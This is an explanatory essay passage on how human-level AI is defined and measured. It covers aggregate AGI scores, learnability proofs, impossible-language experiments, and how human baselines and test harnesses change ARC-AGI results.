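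Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents a "well-educated adult" who has mastered every ability tested, not just someone with a college degree, so many graduates would presumably score less. Scoring also depends partly on judgement, because the definition lists tasks and examples instead of a fixed set of questions, and anyone may grade a system with the best tests available. This makes it harder for a developer to raise a score by training on the questions, but different graders can arrive at different totals.

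### How an average hides a zero

A system that scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth has an average of 90% but a geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) of 0%. The method of combining scores is therefore part of the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a 90% score and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the domain scores along with the total.

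Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes to replace the average with a family of generalised means. For *n* domain scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the mean with exponent *p* is

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ)/*n*)^(1/*p*).

With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and with *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean. The lower the exponent, the less a strong domain can make up for a weak one. If five domains score 100% and five score 20%, the three means are 60%, 45% and 33%.

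Fourati reports that GPT-5 scores 58% with the ordinary average (one point above the total in the table), 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. To avoid choosing a single exponent, Fourati averages the results over all exponents from −1 to 1. GPT-5 then scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%.

These lower figures depend on what replaces a score of zero. GPT-5's true geometric mean is 0%, because it scored zero on memory storage. Fourati gets 16% by replacing that zero with a millionth of full marks. With the scores in the table, the same replacement gives about 15%, but replacing the zero with 1% gives about 39%. No practical test of memory could distinguish a millionth of full marks from none, so there is little reason to prefer one of these figures. The 24% has the same weakness, since it averages over means that depend on the replacement.

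Fourati also observes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a version of Chollet's puzzle benchmark, and that these scores are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because there is no particular reason to expect an overall measure of ten abilities to match the score on one kind of puzzle.

The case for a stricter mean is that some abilities are bottlenecks. A person who can't form new memories would struggle in most jobs, however well they reason. But a blind person with full marks in the other nine domains and none in visual processing would have a geometric mean of 0%, which is absurd as a measure of general intelligence. A plausible rule would have to account for which abilities can substitute for others, and neither the average nor the geometric mean does that.

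Each of these means is 100% only if every domain is at 100%, so Hendrycks and colleagues' standard for a complete AGI is the same whichever mean they use. The choice matters for any threshold below 100%, and it affects whether GPT-5 scored above 50%. Anyone who wants "human-level" to mean the level of a typical person needs a threshold below 100%. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses a system's worst result in each family of abilities instead of a mean, and requires a minimum in every family.

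### A profile of human percentiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, also bases its framework on ten abilities. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs such as speech and text, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Speed isn't on the list because it depends partly on hardware, though Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring it separately.

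In the protocol, evaluators first give the system a wide range of private tasks, which an independent party audits. They then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each ability. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each ability, with no overall score.

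Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median in all ten abilities matches the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. But such a system is more consistently good than a typical person, because few people are above the median in all ten. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. If the scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, one in 11 would be.

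The framework treats tools differently from the CHC-based definition. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a search engine attached to a language model as a workaround that can hide the model's poor memory. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that a model becomes more intelligent when developers build better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A language model that looks up its notes from last week could do well on memory under Burnell and colleagues' framework and badly under the CHC-based definition.

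The paper profiles hypothetical systems, so it doesn't show how any 2026 model compares with people. Burnell and colleagues say good tests are especially scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### Economically valuable work

Jobs provide another standard. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition also does not depend on how a system works, and wages and prices already indicate what people value.

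But "most" could be measured by jobs or by pay. Suppose that an economy has 60 workers who earn $30,000 a year and 40 who earn $90,000, and a machine outperforms only the second group. It outperforms people in 40% of the jobs, but those jobs account for two-thirds of the pay, so it is an AGI only if the definition counts pay. The definition also needs a fixed date for deciding which work counts, because work that machines can do very cheaply may lose most of its market value.

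Other economic definitions use profit. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it can make $1 million within several months. A program could pass by luck, since a fair bet that pays ten times the stake succeeds one time in ten. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have considered a threshold of $100 billion in profit, but object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can make that much too.

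Economic success can also come too late to be a good sign of ability. A system may be able to do a job before the law allows it to or customers trust it to. Morris and colleagues therefore prefer to ask whether a system could do the work, not whether anyone uses it for that work. They add that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear economic value.

An economic definition is the natural choice for predicting effects on employment. It is less suitable for deciding whether a machine has the general abilities of one person, because no single person can do most of the work in an economy.

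### Whether human abilities describe machines

The main objection to the psychological definitions is that psychologists grouped the tests by how human scores vary together, and machine scores may vary differently. For example, a person who can repeat a long list of digits probably has a good working memory for other things too, but a computer can store millions of digits and still lose track of a conversation.

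Researchers call the missing condition *measurement invariance*, which means that a test measures the same thing in two populations. *Position* (2025), a different paper from the one by Morris and colleagues, argues that nobody can interpret a machine's score on a psychological or educational test as evidence of the trait the test measures in people without checking for measurement invariance.

Personality questionnaires fail the check. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which three language models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, and their answers didn't form the five personality factors that psychologists find in people. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) reports that the factors in such questionnaires often split into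 groups that reflect the direction of scoring. This evidence doesn't transfer directly to tests of ability, because a correct solution to a calculus problem is correct whether a person or a model produces it, while a model's claim to be outgoing may mean nothing.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) treats models as if they were people taking an intelligence test. It analyses the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. A single general factor explained 90% of the variation in scores, compared with the 40–60% typical for people. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others, which seems to support the idea of general ability in machines.

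Some of this pattern reflects progress over time. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age. Newer models likewise do better on almost everything. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the general factor still explained 77%. Shared training data could account for some of what remains. He also found that the factor explained 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024. It explained only 64% among four models from late 2024 and 2025, tested on a slightly smaller set of benchmarks, but four models are too few to establish a decline.

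The groupings beneath the general factor don't match the human categories. With that factor removed, scores on school-level arithmetic problems grouped with coding, and competition mathematics grouped with graduate-level science, although the CHC-based definition puts both kinds of mathematics in one domain. But this result also comes from only 19 models, and the link between competition mathematics and science was much weaker among models from mid-2024 than among earlier ones.

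If the categories are partly arbitrary for machines, so are the total scores. Older versions of CHC theory treated memory storage and retrieval as a single ability. Merging them would leave nine equally weighted domains and raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61% without any change to the model.

Burnell and colleagues have a good reply to the objection. Their list can serve as a checklist even if the human factors don't exist in the machine, because it describes what a system should be able to do, not the mechanisms inside it. If people can remember yesterday's conversation and a machine can't, the machine falls short of people in that respect, whether or not "memory" is a natural category for machines.

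This reply justifies conclusions only about the tasks on the checklist. A short intelligence test can support conclusions about how a person would do on many other tasks, because decades of research have shown which abilities go together in people. Machines need broader and more direct testing, at least until researchers have similar evidence about them.

### What these definitions leave out of a theorem

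Good results on such tests can show that a system performs as well as people on certain tasks, and so refute a claim that no machine could. But a theorem about whether human-level ability is learnable needs a probability distribution that determines how often each situation arises, such as *D* in AI-by-Learning or μ in Majumdar's definition, and a list of tasks doesn't provide one.

In the CHC-based definition, each domain contributes 10% of the total score. These weights aren't probabilities, so the 10% for mathematics doesn't mean that people spend a tenth of their time on it. The weights also don't determine which of the endless possible stories a system must remember, or how often each comes up. The Levels of AGI framework leaves even the set of tasks open. Wages can show how much a job is worth to an employer, but not how often each situation arises within it.

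A proof of intractability also needs tasks that can grow without limit, but a set of tests has a fixed size. Its results don't show how much data or computing time a better system would need, so a low score is not evidence that an ability can't be learned. For example, GPT-4 got no points for on-the-spot reasoning, and two years later GPT-5 got seven out of ten.

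## What a proof about learning human behaviour would have to assume

The Ingenia Theorem implies that every fast learner fails on some distribution, but that distribution may differ from learner to learner, so some fast learner could still succeed on the distribution of human behaviour. Guerzhoy doesn't rule out a proof about people, but it would need assumptions that the 2024 paper doesn't supply.

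### A learner that already has the answer

A program with the answer built in can trivially learn any single target. So the claim that every fast learner fails on the human distribution, taken literally, is false if the memory limit *K* is large enough to hold such a program. Nobody can write that program for human behaviour, because nobody knows the answer, but a problem is intractable only if no fast method exists, known or unknown.

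Chess also has a finite number of positions, so we could answer any question about the game immediately from a complete table of best moves, although nobody could ever build one. When computer scientists prove that chess is hard, they mean chess on an *n* × *n* board, where no single table covers every size.

A valid proof therefore has to be about a learner that doesn't know in advance which of many human-like distributions it will face. The learner might have to imitate an unknown person or pick up the language of an unknown community. The proof must specify this class of distributions and show that it contains hard cases. Guerzhoy similarly says that nobody can prove a reduction to human behaviour without a rigorous definition of the human distribution, though it might be possible to check such a reduction empirically.

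### What grows

A proof of intractability also has to assume that problems can grow without limit. Van Rooij and colleagues measure size by *n*, the number of bits that describe a situation. They accept that AI-by-Learning may be solvable in practice for very small *n*, but argue that the computation required becomes astronomical at the scale of real human situations.

However, the situations a person can face are limited in length. Someone who hears 150 words a minute, 16 hours a day, for 80 years hears about 4.2 billion words. There is no human behaviour to match beyond that length, so a theorem about ever larger lengths *n* would have to be about people who live longer and remember more than anyone does. The same is true if *n* is the number of steps in a written calculation or the number of rules someone has memorised.

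Such idealisation is normal in the study of the mind. Nobody has spoken a grammatical sentence of a million words, but linguists write grammars that allow one. But a proof about the idealised person doesn't show at what size the learning problem becomes hard. Cryptographers face the same problem, so they also estimate how much computation known attacks need at particular key sizes. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a computer that tried 10¹⁸ of them a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Nobody has a comparable estimate for learning human behaviour.

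### Secret keys

The most direct way to get a valid proof is to use cryptography. In 1989, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved that if problems such as factoring large numbers are as hard as cryptographers believe, no fast learner can do even slightly better than chance on certain classes of simple programs, including finite-state machines and shallow neural networks. Unlike Hirahara's theorem, this result needs no tight limit on the size of the learner's program. But it assumes more, because factoring could turn out to be easy even if P ≠ NP.

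Van Rooij and colleagues require that Dr. Ingenia's programming language can express programs of roughly these kinds. But a language that can describe human behaviour can also describe much that no human does. Kearns and Valiant's result would apply to people only if the programs that are hard to learn were among those that describe how a possible person behaves.

Some human behaviour is arguably infeasible to learn. A *pseudorandom function* is a rule with a secret key. Like the cipher in Valiant's argument, it is quick to compute with the key, but without the key no fast algorithm can tell its outputs from coin flips. Suppose Clara has memorised a random key. Whenever someone gives her a number, she applies the function with pen and paper and writes down the answer, a 0 or a 1. A fast learner that sees only the numbers and the answers can't predict her next answer noticeably better than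 chance. This is average-case hardness, because it holds for typical keys. If Clara counts as a possible person, and the keys can be of any length, this is a valid proof that some human behaviour is infeasible to learn.

People have enciphered messages by hand for centuries, so Clara's behaviour seems human. A machine that can't predict her answers is in the same position as her colleagues and everyone else who lacks the key, and a machine with its own key could do her job as well as she does. The proof therefore doesn't rule out human-level performance by a machine.

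Even for human-like behaviour, how hard the task is depends on whose behaviour *D* describes. In AI-by-Learning, a response is acceptable if people might give it in that situation. If *D* covers many people with different keys, some write 0 and others write 1, so either answer is acceptable and there is nothing to learn. The task is hard only if *D* describes Clara alone. Van Rooij and colleagues allow *D* to come from one person's cognition, but proving that machines can't copy Clara's secrets is much weaker than proving that they can't behave like people.

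### Twenty bits and a million subsets

Clara also needs paper, and her worksheets would reveal the key. Guerzhoy argues more generally that people carry out long calculations in writing because their working memory is limited, and that learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps.

Parity functions illustrate how large the effect can be. Suppose that someone has secretly chosen some of the positions in a string of 20 bits. Given a string, they answer 1 if an odd number of the chosen positions contain a 1, and 0 otherwise. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets they could have chosen. How hard it is to find the right one depends on the learner:

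- A learner that checks every subset needs few examples. A wrong subset agrees with each random example half the time, so after 30 examples the chance that any wrong one survives is below 0.1%. For 20 bits this takes about 31 million checks at most, which is easy for a computer. For 100 bits there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need 40 trillion years.
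- A learner that uses Gaussian elimination treats each example as an equation. It needs roughly *n*³ steps, or 8,000 for 20 bits and a million for 100 bits.
- A learner that improves its guess little by little gets no guidance. If the chosen positions are 3, 8 and 15, the guess "3 and 8" is right exactly half the time, and so is a guess with no correct position at all.

Neural networks usually learn by small adjustments that reduce their average error, so they face much the same obstacle as the gradual learner. *The subset parity learning problem*, a forum post, compares this to searching with a box that displays "warmer" or "colder", but almost always at random.

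Parity is thus easy for a learner that uses Gaussian elimination but infeasible for one that learns gradually. A proof of hardness for gradual learners wouldn't rule out other methods, but van Rooij and colleagues claim to rule out every method. If a tenth of the answers are wrong, Gaussian elimination fails too, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method to replace it.

Now suppose the person writes down a running tally of the ten chosen positions, updating it at each one. Each change in the tally equals the bit at a single position, so the learner has to test only 20 candidates per step, or 200 in all. With 15 examples, the chance that a wrong position fits the records at any of the steps is below 1%. A gradual learner also gets useful feedback now, because a correct guess about one step is right every time, while a wrong guess is right half the time. For 100 bits and 50 chosen positions,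 there are at most 5,000 candidates to test, instead of 10³⁰ subsets.

In 2022, Wies, Levine and Shashua proved a general version of this for learning with *chain of thought* (training on intermediate steps as well as answers). They showed that some tasks that are infeasible to learn from answers alone become feasible when the data include the steps, provided that each step is simple and depends on only a few earlier results.

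This weakens any defence of the Ingenia Theorem that relies on people's ability to carry out any computation with pen and paper. Each line someone writes is itself a behaviour, and what is already on the page is part of the situation. Perfect data about human behaviour would presumably include those lines. Guerzhoy adds that most of the algorithms people carry out may be known ones or close to them. If the training data contain code for such an algorithm, learning it is probably tractable. He acknowledges that no such code exists for human behaviour in general.

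Many human abilities leave no written steps. People recognise a face or hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say how. Chain-of-thought theory doesn't show that these abilities can be learned. But people aren't executing arbitrary algorithms when they use them, so it isn't clear that the abilities contain anything like a cipher or a hidden parity.

### Which part of behaviour has to be hard

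A proof could also show that no fast method learns one particular part of human behaviour. Guerzhoy replies that the part would have to be "interesting", meaning that the learning problem matters in itself. Unlearnable parts that don't matter are easy to find. For example, someone could encipher 20-bit messages with a one-time pad, a list of secret random bits used only once. Each of the 1,048,576 possible outputs is then equally likely, so no learner can predict the output, even with unlimited computing power. The learner fails only because the data omit the pad, and omitting what a behaviour depends on can make other behaviour unpredictable in the same way.

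One way to exclude such cases is to require that other people could learn the behaviour from the same information. This is a fair standard for comparing machines with people, but it defeats the proof that no feasible learner is possible. If people can learn the behaviour, and human thought is a tractable form of computation, then at least one feasible learner exists, even if it needs a human inductive bias that nobody knows how to build into a machine.

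That leaves abilities that people have but didn't acquire from the kind of data available to the machine. They might be innate, or people might learn them through bodily experience that leaves no record. A proof about these abilities would matter for human-level AI, because a machine without them could fall short of any ordinary person. The proof would have to show both that people have the ability and that a fast learner can't acquire it from recorded behaviour. Researchers have argued about this longest in the case of language.

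### Gold's theorem and children

In 1967, the computer scientist E. Mark Gold studied a learner that hears sentences of an unknown language one at a time and guesses a grammar after each. The sentences may come in any order, as long as each one appears at some point. The learner succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct grammar. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

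In one imaginary language, the only sentence is "ha". A second has "ha" and "ha ha", a third also has "ha ha ha", and so on. Another language allows any number of repetitions. A speaker says "ha" until the learner guesses the first language, then adds "ha ha" until it guesses the second, and so on. If the learner never guesses the current finite language, the speaker keeps using that language, and the learner fails to identify it. If the learner guesses each finite language in turn, the speaker eventually produces every sentence of the infinite language, but the learner never stops changing its guess. The learner therefore fails on at least one of the languages, however much computing power it has.

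Children learn languages, so one of the theorem's assumptions had to be wrong for them. Gold suggested that the class of human languages might be smaller than linguists supposed, that children might receive corrections nobody had noticed, or that real speech might not come in an arbitrary order. Many linguists favoured a smaller class and took the theorem as support for innate knowledge of grammar. But in 1969 James Horning showed that a broad class of grammars can be learned without corrections if the sentences come at random with stable probabilities. The theorem alone couldn't decide between these explanations, because nobody had shown that the class of languages it covered was the class of human languages.

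The Ingenia Theorem has the same gap as Gold's theorem, but everyone already knew that the learners in Gold's case succeed, whereas it is still disputed whether machines can learn human behaviour as a whole. The evidence that they can learn language has become much stronger. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, observe that people can now hold long, fluent and coherent conversations with leading language models. They argue that this success counts against the view that innate biases must be strict rules specific to language, though it doesn't refute innate biases altogether.

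### Experiments with impossible languages

If a learner's success depends on its inductive bias, researchers can study that bias by changing what it learns. The linguist Noam Chomsky and others claimed in 2023 that language models learn languages that are impossible for people just as well as they learn real ones. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this by training GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on English and on altered versions of it. They compared the models' *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely options.

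Some versions shuffled or reversed the words. Others placed a marker for the verb's number four words or four tokens after the verb instead of directly after it. A rule that depends on counting words is a standard example of what linguists consider impossible. Every altered version was harder for GPT-2 to learn than its control. Random shuffling was the hardest, while the counting rules barely changed perplexity. In a closer test, the models learned to predict where the distant marker would appear, though less well than when it came directly after the verb.

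Kallini and colleagues made one set of altered languages by reordering all English sentences of the same length in the same way. Anyone who knew the rule could restore the original sentences, so the shuffling destroyed no information, but GPT-2 learned these languages much less well than English. As with parity, the difficulty came from a poor match between the learner and the pattern. The researchers suggest that GPT-2 favours languages in which words that help predict each other are close together, and that people may do so too.

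Later experiments gave mixed results. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small on 12 languages, with about 10 million words for English, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years. The models generally learned real languages more easily than altered versions of them, and the only exception, in Italian, was not statistically significant. But the models didn't separate real languages from impossible ones overall. Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English with its words shuffled in groups of three.

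Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found no reliable preference for real languages. They compared nine languages with six altered versions each, and the real language was easier in only 28 of the 54 cases, about what chance would produce. In seven of the nine languages, the model didn't favour the real version over a complete reversal. Ziv and colleagues divided text into tokens differently from the earlier studies and used different training settings. They acknowledge that such choices could reverse the results, but argue that a sound method shouldn't be so fragile. If GPT-2 does prefer real languages, the preference is evidently weak for some of these changes. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) again found a clear advantage for natural language, but with only one training run per condition.

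According to *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), the linguist Tim Hunter found a confound in the design of the original study. In the control language, the marker directly follows the verb, a rule that needs no knowledge of phrase structure. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether models prefer rules based on phrases to rules based on counting, as linguists say people do.

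Researchers disagree about what it would mean if language models failed to separate possible from impossible languages. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that if language models can learn even some impossible languages, that is enough to reject them as models of human learning. Futrell and Mahowald reply that people may not pass this test either, because participants in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as fast and as accurately as real Italian. Better evidence about people is hard to get. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) points out that adults in such experiments already know a language, and that raising children on an impossible one would be deeply unethical.

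This dispute is about whether models learn in a human-like way. A model that learns reversed Italian as easily as Italian has still learned Italian, so a lack of human bias is no evidence that machines can't reach human-level language. But a small model with low perplexity is still far from human-level language. The experiments are more useful for illustrating what the 2024 theorem omits, which is that real languages have regularities a general-purpose learner can exploit. A hardness proof about language would have to show that some essential part of it lacks such regularities.

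### Whether evolution settles the matter

Guerzhoy treats the fact that evolution produced human minds as evidence against claims that human-level language is out of reach. But evolution may have faced an easy case of a hard problem, so its success can't refute a theorem about the worst case. It is better understood as evidence about the human case, which the theorem doesn't settle.

Judging by a rough calculation, blind search is an implausible explanation for how intelligence evolved. Suppose, generously, that 10⁴⁰ organisms have ever lived. If each had tried a different design, they could have covered every design that can be specified in about 133 bits, or 66 letters of DNA. The human genome has about three billion letters. This comparison doesn't give the odds of finding intelligence, because many different genomes would produce an intelligent animal. Natural selection works because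 partial improvements also help an organism survive.

A hidden parity offers no partial improvements. In Valiant's 2009 mathematical model of evolution, parity functions can't evolve, for much the same reason that a gradual learner can't find them. So if human intelligence evolved by a series of useful steps, finding it was not like finding a hidden parity, which is evidence against the idea that learning human behaviour is hard in the way that breaking ciphers is.

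The main reply is Rich and colleagues' argument that appealing to evolution only moves the intractability elsewhere. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes evolution can solve any problem without difficulty. But the argument rests on another general hardness result, and Earth's environments may be among the easy cases. It therefore shows that evolution's success needs an explanation, but doesn't rule that success out.

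Evolution took billions of years to produce human intelligence, so it doesn't show that engineers could build a human-level machine within decades. Evolution also didn't learn from records of behaviour, and those records may leave out something essential. But they contain the results of human evolution and culture, so engineers have finished examples to copy, which evolution lacked.

Kosoy suggests that evolution succeeded by luck. If so, some step towards human intelligence was presumably useless until it was complete, just as a guess at a parity function is useless if it leaves out one position.

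## Which people, which tasks and which test conditions set the human level

Since nobody has a proof either way about human behaviour, most claims that a machine is or isn't human-level depend on tests that compare its performance with people's. These tests need a human baseline, the measured human performance that a system has to match. The baseline depends on which people were tested, which tasks they did and under what conditions. Changing any of these can change whether the same system counts as human-level.

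### Five human scores on one test

ARC-AGI, Chollet's puzzle benchmark, shows how much the choice matters. In its first two versions, each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and only an exact answer counts.

For the second version, *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 407 people, who received at least $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each task they solved. They solved 62% of the test grids they attempted, including grids from tasks that the researchers later dropped. The paper also gives figures of 66% of attempted grids and 75% when each task counts equally. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) puts the average test-taker at 60%. But every task in the finished benchmark was solved by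 at least two people, so its makers describe it as fully solvable by humans.

The average success rate over tasks differs from the average over attempts because some tasks had more attempts than others. If five of ten people solve one task and two of two solve another, the average over tasks is 75%, but the average over attempts is 58% (seven of 12).

Vahdati and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, scored 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Whether that is human-level depends on the standard:

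| Human standard | Human score | Opus 4.6 (68.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average test-taker | 60% | Above |
| All attempted grids, including dropped tasks | 62% | Above |
| Attempted grids, the paper's second count | 66% | Above |
| Average over tasks | 75% | Below |
| Tasks that at least two people solved | 100% | Below |

Another model in the survey, Gemini 3 Deep Think, scored 84.6%, which is above every standard except the last, which sets human performance at 100%. Vahdati and colleagues use that last standard to measure the gap between people and machines, and they list a gap of about 46 points for GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 54.2%. Measured from the average test-taker's score, the gap would be about six points.

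The 100% is the score of a panel, not of any one person, and panels do much better than their members. If ten people each had a 30% chance of solving a given task, independently of one another, there would be an 85% chance that at least two of them solved it. If each had a 60% chance, the figure would be 99.8%. Chollet and colleagues removed tasks that fewer than two people had solved, so the panel was bound to score 100% on the tasks that remained.

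*ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of analogies, did not apply this filter. Its human participants averaged about 69%, and 96% of the tasks were solved by at least two of them. The other eight tasks stayed in the benchmark, including one that involved Kepler's second law of planetary motion, which only one of six participants knew.

The panel standard is the right comparison for asking whether a machine can do whatever some person can do, but not for asking whether it does as well as a typical person. *H-ARC* (2024) reports that for 98.8% of the tasks in the first version of ARC-AGI, at least one of about ten people recruited online found the solution. It argues that human intelligence can therefore, in principle, solve nearly all of them. If the human score combines several people's answers, it seems fair to let several AI systems combine theirs.

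### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

The third version replaces puzzles with small games, called environments, each with several levels. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, measures how many actions a player needs to finish each level when playing a game for the first time. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not add to the total.

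Let *h* be the human baseline for a level and *a* the number of actions the system took. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, gives the score for a completed level as

*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²).

An unfinished level scores zero. If the human baseline is 40 actions, a system that finishes in 40 scores 100%, one that takes 80 scores 25%, and one that takes 120 scores 11%. The evaluators stop a system once it has used five times the baseline, when it could score only 4%. A system that beats the baseline can score up to 115%, which lets it make up for a slower level.

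Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the fifth has 5/15. A game's score can't exceed the total weight of the completed levels, so a system that finishes only the first three levels, at human speed, gets 6/15, or 40%. A system that finishes all five but always takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. The measure ranks the first system higher, though many people would say that only the second one solved the game.

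The baseline *h* is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so the many people who got stuck have no effect on it. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the figures for the 25 public games add up to 342 plays, and 145 of them (42%) ended with every level solved. In one game with six levels, ten people played, four finished, and two didn't complete even the first level. If all ten had matched the baseline on every level they completed, their average score would have been only 46%.

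A score of 100% therefore means matching a typical *successful* player on every level of every game, which few people would manage. ARC Prize ranks the models on private games, which it made harder than the public ones, so the average person probably scores lower on them.

ARC Prize first used the second-best player on each level as its human baseline. It switched to the median player after finding that luck could decide the result, because an early choice sometimes ruled out the shortest solution. If the second-best player took 20 actions and the median player took 30, a system that took 30 would score 44% under the old rule and 100% under the new one.

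The new baseline had little practical effect in spring 2026, when every leading model scored below 1%, but the order at the top changed. The Decoder listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at launch, with 0.37% to Opus 4.6's 0.25%. The revised paper lists Opus 4.6 first, with 0.50% to Gemini's 0.40%. The new baseline can't be the only cause of these changes, because it made scoring more lenient, yet GPT-5.4's score fell.

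### One model, two harnesses

By September 2026, the leading score on ARC-AGI-3 was no longer close to zero, and the dispute had moved to test conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model on the same private games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came mainly from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what the model can remember.

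A game can take hundreds of moves. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, so if it works out a rule on move 50 but writes a poor note, it may have to work out the rule again on move 60. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories to fit the context window.

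The two headline scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings, but that explains little of the gap. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the other, which gives it better memory. At "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. Astra therefore scored higher with better memory at "none" than with the Standard harness at "high".

ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models from different companies, because it gives them all the same interface and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The case for the Provider Adapter is stronger when comparing a machine with people. The human testers could remember their earlier thoughts, so a test that takes this ability away from the machine gives it a handicap that no person had. But the inability to keep track of a long task without special software may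 be a weakness that a test of general intelligence ought to find. The psychological definitions of AGI differ over the same question of tools and memory.

Some help clearly goes too far. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers at Duke University built while looking at a few public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. The gain evidently came from strategies that people had built into the software and that suited some games. This objection doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter in the same way, because its memory features weren't written for particular games.

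Mixing harnesses produces false comparisons. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, OpenAI (2026) had already reported in July that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did far better when it could keep its reasoning. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first on the official harness. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports of Astra's launch, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still a very large improvement over Sol.

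Astra's efficiency also depends on which resource is counted. In its maximum-effort run with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By this measure it is more efficient than the typical successful player. But *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the score doesn't penalize time or internal computation.

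People are much cheaper than the 99.9% run, which cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Since people often fail, a fairer figure for them is the cost per game solved, which is about $35 at the success rate for the public games, including the $5 bonus. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can "as efficiently as a human can", and a system can meet that definition when efficiency is measured in actions but miss it by a factor of ten when it is measured in money.

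Previous practice is a further condition, and a harder one to equalise. The human testers had never seen the games, but a model may have trained on many similar tasks, which would count as prior experience under Chollet's definition of intelligence. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that when Gemini 3 was given earlier puzzles as grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or of colours, its reasoning used the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers. This shows that the model's training had included the puzzle format, but not that it had memorised any answers. It could have learned the format from the public puzzles, which are all over the internet, and the test puzzles are private.

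### Who the humans are

ARC Prize documents its human testing unusually well, so readers can see who took part. Its ARC-AGI-3 testers were nearly 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, who came to a testing centre in San Francisco. They aren't a representative sample of Americans, let alone of humanity. By contrast, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), only two people tested the private puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI. They scored 97% and 98%.

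Many benchmarks have no human baseline. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences up to 2024 to assess their *construct validity*, which is how well a score supports claims about the ability the test is supposed to measure. A keyword search and a language model narrowed about 46,000 papers to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected 445 for close reading. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks included a comparison with a human baseline, so about two-thirds can't by themselves support any claim about human level.

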